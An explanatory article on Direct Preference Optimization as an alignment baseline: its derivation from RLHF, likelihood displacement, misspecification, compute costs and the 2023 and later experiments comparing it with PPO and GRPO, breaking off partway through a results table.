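# Direct Preference Optimization as an alignment baseline, and its limits on diverse reasoning and error checking

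## Instruction training and the place of DPO in it

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences. Many research teams now use DPO as a baseline for other methods. Critics object that DPO gives a model little incentive to reason in more than one way or to catch its own mistakes. Judging that objection requires knowing how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant, and where DPO comes in that process.

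### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous corpus of text. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with another question, because many web pages contain lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for what developers now call post-training.

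The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers gather prompts with example responses and train the model to imitate those responses token by token. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and judge outputs, and its SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts.

Imitation requires someone to write a good response, and it contains no examples of what to avoid. Preference training, the second stage and the one DPO belongs to, uses comparisons, which people can often supply more easily than expert demonstrations. Each preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. For the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue," the chosen response might be "Sunlight has all the colours mixed up in it, and the air bounces the blue part around the most, so blue comes at you from everywhere." The rejected one might be "Scattering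 intensity varies with the inverse fourth power of wavelength." Both are true. The label records that a judge preferred the first, but not why or by how much.

Many recent pipelines add a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates its own attempts at a task, a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the code's unit tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) ran all three stages on the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, using 2.15 million example responses for SFT, 260,000 preference pairs for DPO and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

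One practical reason to run SFT first is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, describes a first run whose reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task. On a later project, SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples was enough for some attempts to pass the checker, and the model began to learn.

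Teams working on checkable problems tend to leave out preference training. Verma usually skips it, arguing that it teaches taste and that a program judges correctness more reliably than a learned judge. This is one practitioner's rule, drawn from runs on one or a few GPUs, and it has more to do with the usual data than with the method. Preference labels don't have to be based on taste. A team can mark a correct solution as chosen and a wrong one as rejected, and Verma notes that the labels can also come from safety filters or from outcomes in production.

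### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, preference training mostly meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from the end of SFT, used to measure how far the policy has moved.

In RLHF, the SFT model first generates several responses to each prompt, and people rank them. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs, and the comparison set covered 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

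The second step fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is a network, in OpenAI's case an SFT model with its last layer replaced, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired contests, connects such numbers to human choices. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, then

P(a judge prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

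where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. For one pair this loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and about 3.05 when it trails by 3. Because the formula predicts a probability, it leaves room for labellers who disagree. It does assume that one scale of quality lies behind everybody's choices, which is a stronger assumption than it looks.

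In the third step the policy generates responses to further prompts (31,000 of them at OpenAI), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards high scores. Left alone, this tends to go wrong. The reward model has learned from responses that resemble those of the SFT model, and a policy that drifts far from them can arrive at text that scores well and reads badly. So RLHF maximises a reward with a penalty for drift:

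average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If a prompt allows only two responses, and the reference model gives each 50% while the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes each unit of divergence.

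Rafailov and colleagues say the KL penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and maintains the variety of responses, preventing a collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty does favour variety, but a fairly small difference in reward can outweigh it. In the two-response example, a policy that always gives the same response has a divergence of only ln 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and one response has a reward just 0.5 higher than the other, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives the better response more than 99% of the time.

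The method worked by its own standard, human preference. OpenAI's labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### PPO, GRPO and the models they keep in memory

Most of the engineering work in RLHF is in the third step, for which OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. A score of 0.7 may be good for a hard prompt but poor for an easy one, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score. The *advantage* is the actual score minus the predicted score. PPO raises the probability of the tokens in a response when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. It also clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved roughly 20% from its value at the time of sampling, PPO stops moving it further.

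*HetRL* (2025), a paper on running this kind of training across mixed hardware, describes one round of PPO. The policy generates responses. The reference model computes the log-probability of every token in them, the reward model scores each response, and the critic produces value estimates. Then the policy and the critic update their parameters. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) also gives these four models as the minimum. The reference and reward models only run forwards, while the policy and the critic also need memory for gradients and optimiser state. The models can differ in size. OpenAI used reward models of 6 billion parameters throughout, partly to save computation and partly because training them at 175 billion could be unstable.

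Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning, removes the critic. For each prompt the policy generates a group of responses, say eight or sixteen, and the average of the group takes over the critic's job:

advantage of a response = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In Verma's example of GRPO, four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO depends on samples that differ in reward, because if all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. When a program does the scoring, GRPO also needs no reward model.

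DPO removes the reward model, the critic and the sampling. Under the Bradley-Terry model and the KL-penalised objective, one can write the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so a single classification loss on the preference pairs replaces the second and third steps of RLHF.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Source of the signal | Sampling during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
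| RLHF with PPO | policy, critic | reward model, reference model | learned reward model | yes |
| GRPO with verifiable rewards | policy | reference model, if there is a KL penalty | checking program | yes, a group per prompt |
| DPO | policy | reference model | labels on preference pairs | no |

### Several routes to an answer, and a check on it

When a problem takes several steps, current models usually write them out before the final answer. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. Suppose a car park holds 20 vehicles, all of them cars or motorcycles, with 56 wheels between them. How many are cars?

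One solution uses algebra. With c cars and m motorcycles, c + m = 20 and 4c + 2m = 56. Subtracting twice the first equation from the second gives 2c = 16, so there are 8 cars. Another solution uses no equations. If all 20 vehicles were motorcycles, there would be 40 wheels, 16 too few. Replacing a motorcycle with a car adds 2 wheels, so there must be 8 cars. Now suppose a third sample from the same model sets up the equations correctly but solves for m instead of c, gets 12, and reports 12 cars.

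*Reasoning diversity* is the number of different valid solution routes among a model's samples for one prompt. The example has two such routes. Ten samples that solve the equations in slightly different words would count as one route, and the faulty sample adds none. *Answer diversity* is how much the final responses differ, ignoring the reasoning trace. Every correct sample here ends in 8, so the reasoning can vary while the answer stays the same.

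In *self-verification*, a model checks its own work, which includes detecting its own errors. In the example, one line of arithmetic is enough to find the error. Twelve cars and eight motorcycles have 48 + 16 = 64 wheels, but the problem gives 56. A model can do this without access to the right answer, as long as it has the habit of putting its result back into the question. Many errors are harder to catch. A wrong date in a biography, for instance, may contradict nothing else on the page.

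Variety matters when a model is used with *majority voting*, which means sampling several answers to the same question and returning the most frequent. The practice is common enough to appear in benchmark tables. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) lists scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, as Maj@8, a vote over eight samples. If each sample is right 60% of the time and the samples err independently, the right answer wins an outright majority among nine samples about 73% of the time. If all nine instead follow the same reasoning and make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single sample, and the computation spent on the other eight is wasted.

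Independent errors can come from different solution routes or from random slips along a single route, so a model can gain from voting even with little reasoning diversity in the strict sense. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model is right only 40% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority vote over nine independent samples is right just 27% of the time. More samples lower that figure further, so fixing the problem requires checking the answer itself.

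Self-verification also matters when there is no vote, as in most ordinary use. Someone who asks the car-park question once and gets the third sample sees "12 cars" with no sign that the answer is doubtful. Preference training can make errors rarer without making the model better at noticing those that remain. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT could still make simple mistakes and fail to spot a false premise in an instruction.

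## What the DPO loss optimises

RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty. This problem has an exact mathematical solution, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss.

### The best policy for a given reward

Let x be a prompt, y a response and r(x, y) the reward. π(y|x) is the probability that a policy π gives to y after x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and π_ref is the reference model. For each prompt, RLHF maximises

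E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where E is the average over responses drawn from π, and log is the natural logarithm. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ].

Since r/β is the same as log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm. That leaves the average of log( π / (π_ref × exp(r/β)) ). The denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it summed to one, so the next step is to divide it by its own sum:

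Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ),

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Written in terms of π*, the quantity to minimise equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The normaliser Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the KL divergence affects which policy is best. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If β is 0.1 and one response has a reward 0.5 higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e⁵, about 148, which is how the earlier two-response example reached 99%. At β = 1, the factor is only 1.65.

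Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of just 20 tokens. PPO instead approximates π* by sampling responses.

### From rewards to log-ratios

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one (the usual letters, for "win" and "lose"). Then

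P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, where π* stands. The subscript θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. Training then looks for the θ that makes the recorded preferences most probable, which means minimising

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ],

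where the average now runs over the preference pairs in the dataset.

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the separate network's score replaced by β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the *implicit reward*. This reward is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the probability is lower. Computing the loss for each preference pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model, and can be implemented in a few lines of code.

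The DPO loss has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. In practice, RLHF averages its KL penalty over whatever the policy currently generates, so it penalises drift anywhere in that output, while the DPO loss measures change only on the two responses in each pair.

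Dropping β log Z(x) does not restrict which preferences DPO can represent, at least in theory. Two reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone produce the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log( π / π_ref ), the one for which Z(x) equals 1. They also show that the normaliser cancels when the derivation is extended from pairs to full rankings using the Plackett-Luce model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry for two responses.

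### Reading the gradient

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to θ raise the loss fastest, and steps the opposite way. With r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient is

∇L(θ) = −β E[ σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ].

The bracket on the right contains a push up on the chosen response and a push down on the rejected one. The σ term is a single number that multiplies both. It is near 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, 0.5 when they are equal, and near 0 when the order is clearly right. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. (One line in the original paper's appendix has the sign inside σ reversed, which would give the largest weight to pairs already in the right order. The formula in its main text is the correct one.)

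Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weight, when training simply raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones.

The DPO loss applies one weight to each pair, with no separate weights for individual steps, and the preference label does not indicate where a mistake is. Suppose the rejected response is the faulty car-park solution that reports 12 cars. If it opens with exactly the same words as the chosen solution, the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel. After the first differing word, the loss pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected solution with the same weight, including any correct algebra.

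### One pair with β = 0.1

This example uses β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code. At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios and the gap between them are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693 and the weight is 0.5.

Suppose that training then opens a gap of 20 nats (units of natural logarithm). The two implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the loss falls to −log σ(2) = 0.127 and the weight to σ(−2) = 0.12. All else being equal, the gradient from this pair is about a quarter as large as it was at the start.

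Twenty nats is a factor of about 485 million in the relative odds of the two responses. Small changes per token can add up to this because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If each response has 200 tokens, raising the log-probability of each token by 0.05 nats in one response and lowering it by 0.05 nats in the other is enough.

A gap of 20 can come about in very different ways:

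| Change in log-probability of chosen response | Change in log-probability of rejected response | Gap | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +10 | −10 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −20 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −30 | −50 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −10 | 0 | −10 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

In the fourth row, the chosen response has become about ten trillion times less probable, yet the loss is the same as in the second row because adding any constant to both log-ratios leaves it unchanged. This is harmless for a reward model, but DPO's scores come from probabilities, which must sum to one over all responses. If both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it, and the loss on that pair doesn't depend on which ones.

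### Zero loss with the chosen response at 0.2

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains a single pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second.

| | Response 1 (chosen) | Response 2 (rejected) | Response 3 (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
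| A policy with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The policy with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the middle row gives the rejected response a probability of zero, so the gap is infinite and the loss is zero. A real model can only approach this, because it never assigns a probability of exactly zero. But the probability of the chosen response has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, and the probability of the third response, which no judge compared with anything, has risen to 0.8.

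Any other split of probability between the first and third responses also has zero loss, as long as the first keeps some. Nothing in the data makes one split better than another, and the one that training reaches depends on the network and the optimiser. In the middle row, the third response has a positive implicit reward, β log(0.8/0.5), and the chosen response has a negative one, β log(0.2/0.3), so the third ranks higher even though no label supports that ranking.

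Unlike the DPO loss, the SFT loss on the chosen response reaches zero only when that response has probability 1. This is good if the chosen response is the best available, but less good if it is one of several acceptable answers (see the section on reasoning diversity).

In the same paper, Yin and colleagues trained code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 preference pairs. Every 100 updates, they measured the average log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Under SFT, the chosen responses became steadily more probable. Under DPO, all the tracked responses became less probable, especially the rejected ones and their close variants. Running SFT first did not stop the chosen responses from becoming less probable during DPO. They argue that the lost probability went to whatever output the model already favoured most, which earlier researchers had named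 the squeezing effect.

Whether this drop in the chosen response's probability does damage depends on which unlisted response gains probability. Yin and colleagues argue that the drop can hurt when the chosen program already passes all its tests, since there is little to gain by moving away from it. When the aim is faster code, the chosen program may be merely the better of two slow ones, and the probability may move to a faster program, although nothing in the loss ensures that it will.

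### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

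Earlier explanations for the drop in the preferred response's probability had pointed to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or long responses. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues used a single prompt with one-token answers in each run. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one pair of tokens, and repeated the run ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average of the largest drop in each run. Some of the tokens that gained probability differ from the preferred one only in a capital letter or a leading space.

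| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes | |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | no | yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes | |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | maybe, no, never |

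The size of the drop in the chosen answer's probability is a poor guide to the harm. When Llama-3-8B's fell from 0.99 to 0.03, most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", so a user would hardly notice. The drop is harmful when the chosen and rejected answers are close in meaning; for example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" can make it say "Yes".

A language model stores a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. It scores a possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with an internal vector that represents the text so far. A DPO step moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated token.

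An example with made-up two-dimensional vectors shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Let "No" be (−1, 0.2), "Never" (−1.3, 0.9) and "Yes" (1, 0.2), with the first number roughly representing agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (0.3, −0.7). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −0.44, "Never" by −1.02 and "Yes" by +0.16. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Once "Never" has almost no probability left to lose, further steps move probability from "No" to "Yes".

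For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) score. To compute it, they sum the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. Higher scores mean more similar responses. On standard preference datasets, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to the displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

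Their most worrying result came from using DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. The effect is therefore avoidable and depends a lot on which pairs are used. The one-token runs are artificial, but the refusal experiment used full responses, and chosen responses also lost probability in the code experiments.

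### When DPO and the reward-model route agree

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under certain conditions. Both must use the same reference model, the same β and the same preferences. The reference model must give every response a positive probability, and the policy must be flexible enough to represent any distribution over responses. Judges must choose according to a Bradley-Terry model with one underlying reward. The comparisons must connect all the responses to a prompt, and there must be enough labels to reveal the true preference probabilities. Training must also reach the minimum.

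A language model almost automatically meets the condition that probabilities be positive, because the softmax never outputs zero. The other conditions are harder to meet, and some fail even with unlimited data.

Human preferences may not fit a single reward. Suppose that judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that they prefer A to C about 99% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no set of rewards fits all three numbers, and DPO's result depends on which pairs are in the data. The implicit reward for A ends up far above the reward for C if most pairs are A–B and B–C, but only slightly above it if most are A–C. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the DPO optimum is independent of how a team samples its responses if and only if the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly. More data of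 the same kind does not help. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the same pairs has the same problem, so the two methods can agree while both misrepresent the judges.

They do differ when the model's flexibility is limited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response combinations, so it generally cannot represent the true reward as an implicit reward. DPO then finds the closest reward the model can represent, and which one is closest depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

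In their example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability one third. Nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which also lowers the probability of response 2, the best of the three. With β = 10, matching the true preference between 1 and 3 requires θ = 0.1. The probabilities become 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. RLHF with the true reward would instead move θ to about −0.05. Its average reward could never end up below the starting value, because the policy can always stay at the reference model, which incurs no penalty.

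The labels in this example are perfect and unlimited, so collecting more labels or more accurate ones would not prevent the reversal. But a one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model, and the general analysis relies on an approximation that is accurate for large β, well above the 0.1 that is common in practice. The example proves that such reversals can happen, but it provides little evidence about how often they happen in models with billions of parameters.

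Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if RLHF's best policy gives each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one, the chosen response's true reward is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. RLHF multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by about 148, which still leaves the rejected response almost seven times as probable.

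This seems too strong a condition for equivalence. The derivation above never uses it, and with exact preference probabilities DPO would stop at the same sevenfold odds. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF ends up preferring the rejected response in such cases. But their warning about the loss is sound. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, so the loss can be low while the policy still prefers the rejected response. At one nat per token, a chosen response 50 tokens longer than its rival starts with a log-probability about 50 nats lower. With β at 0.1, by the time the policy gives the two responses equal probability, the loss is already below 0.01 and the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so training does little more to make the chosen response the likelier one.

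Two of the conditions fail when data is finite. The first is that the preference probabilities are known. If 88% of judges prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1, the loss averaged over many judges is lowest at a gap of 20 nats, and training should stop there. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the best estimate of the preference probability 100% and the best gap infinite. The gap stays finite only because the pair's weight diminishes as the gap grows, other pairs affect it, and training ends. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which this tendency leads to degenerate policies that give even preferred responses almost no probability.

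The second is coverage. If comparisons linked every possible response, they would fix the gaps between log-ratios, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would then fix the level of each. A real dataset contains only a few of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt, and the rest are like the third response in the example from Yin and colleagues.

A reward model trained on the same pairs has no labels for those responses either, but it still scores them. In RLHF, the policy generates such responses during training and receives their scores, so it can get a low reward if it drifts towards bad text. The scores may be wrong, but offline DPO has no scoring step at all. Its implicit reward may also be a weaker guide on unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues (2024), cited by Yang and colleagues, found that it generalised significantly worse than an explicit reward model when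 the test data differed from the training data.

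## Why DPO serves as a baseline

Despite these weaknesses, many teams run DPO before any other preference-training method. A team with a fine-tuned model and preference pairs can start without training a reward model, and the training loop is much like ordinary SFT. This makes DPO a convenient baseline for more elaborate methods, provided the comparison is fair.

### What a preference pair costs

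Computing the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss takes four forward passes per preference pair, and computing the gradient takes two backward passes through the policy. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so each pair takes about as much arithmetic as eight forward passes.

A team can compute the reference model's two log-probabilities for each pair once, before training, because neither the model nor the pairs change during a run. For 260,000 pairs, that means storing 520,000 numbers, or about 2 megabytes, and the reference model doesn't have to stay in GPU memory during training. If training goes through the data only once, this saves memory but no computation. With three passes, it also reduces the computation per pair from 24 forward-pass equivalents to 20. The stored values are no longer valid if someone changes the reference model, the prompt template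 or the length at which the code truncates responses.

PPO and GRPO keep generating new responses, so they can't compute these numbers in advance. The table compares the computation for two responses, assuming all networks are the same size and each response contributes to one update.

| Method | Forward passes, including generation | Backward passes | Total in forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
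| DPO | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| GRPO with a checking program and no KL penalty | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| GRPO with a reward model and a KL penalty | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| PPO | 12 | 4 | 20 |

By this count, GRPO with a checking program appears to need as little compute as DPO. In practice it takes more GPU time, partly because it needs a group of responses to each prompt. A group of eight takes 32 forward-pass equivalents. Generation is also slower than scoring for the same amount of arithmetic, because a model can score all the tokens of a finished response in parallel but has to write a response one token at a time. A 500-token response takes 500 sequential steps, and at each step the GPU rereads the model's weights from memory, about 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. Generating many responses together spreads these reads across the responses but does not eliminate them.

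Memory can limit which methods a team can run. Standard mixed-precision training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, which is 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. DPO with stored reference log-probabilities needs that much, plus working space. PPO with a critic of the same size needs twice as much, plus 28 GB for the frozen reference and reward models.

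Generating the preference pairs also takes compute, which a count of training compute alone misses. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on the same chat prompts. For DPO, they sampled eight responses to each of 7,560 prompts before training, about 60,000 in all. Their GRPO runs took 120 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, or about 61,000 responses. DPO therefore needed about as many responses as GRPO, but generated them earlier. It saves compute when the pairs are reused. A team can train ten models with different settings on the same pairs, while ten GRPO runs would need about 610,000 responses. A team that uses a public preference dataset doesn't have to generate any responses for DPO.

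DPO takes little enough compute to serve as a routine final step in experiments about something else. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems, then put every model through the same SFT and DPO stages to see whether the differences from pretraining would survive. They estimate that training one model from start to finish takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 at $1.75 per GPU-hour.

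By a rough calculation, DPO needs very little of this compute. The preference data listed in the paper adds up to 259,922 pairs. If a prompt and response together average 1,000 tokens, one pass through those pairs takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At the speed Tice and colleagues report for pretraining, that is 18 GPU-hours, less than 0.1% of the total. DPO code seldom runs as efficiently as pretraining code, but even at a third of the speed, the share would be below 0.3%.

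### The experiments of 2023

A baseline that takes little compute is useful only if it also performs reasonably well. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2-large was trained to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so the experimenters could measure success directly. They did 22 training runs across several methods, varying the setting that controls drift from the reference model: a KL target between 3 and 12 for PPO, and β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Both matter because a policy can often gain reward just by drifting further.

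DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. Optimising those scores perfectly would have given the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, so that version of PPO fell short because of its optimisation. This is good evidence that DPO is easier to optimise, at least for a small model writing short passages.

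The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary over a human-written one about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. Both results used a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO got much worse, while DPO's performance dropped less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

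Rafailov and colleagues also had 272 people compare summaries from the two methods. The respondents preferred DPO's summaries, sampled at temperature 0.25, to PPO's, sampled at temperature 0, in 58% of cases. If each respondent gave one independent judgement, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the preference for DPO is probably real but its size is uncertain.

DPO's win rate in the same comparison depended on GPT-4's instructions. It was 47% when GPT-4 was asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when it was also asked which was more concise. The experimenters sensibly chose the second prompt for their main results, because it matched human judgements better and because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Still, the change in wording moved DPO's win rate by seven points, more than its four-point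 lead over PPO in the main summarisation test.

The third task, single replies in a dialogue, had a weak PPO baseline. The experimenters found no prompt or temperature that made the only available PPO model, a public one, better than a 2.8-billion-parameter base model. They instead compared DPO with sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better with a fraction of the computation per answer, but this provides little evidence of how it would have compared with a well-trained PPO model.

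DPO won the summarisation experiment with little tuning of β, which makes the result harder to dismiss than a win over an untuned rival. But all three tasks reward style or brief summaries, and none requires a multi-step solution that a model could get wrong halfway through.

### Later comparisons with PPO and GRPO

The comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues covers larger models and more kinds of tests. They used SFT on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to produce eight starting models, half of them trained to write out a plan before answering. All three methods used the same prompts and reward model.

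The table gives the average score over the eight starting points, calculated from the paper's results. The chat score combines three benchmarks in which a stronger language model judges the responses. IFEval and IFBench check whether a response obeys explicit constraints such as "do not use commas". MATH-500 is a set of hard maths problems.

| Stage | Chat | IFEval | IFBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
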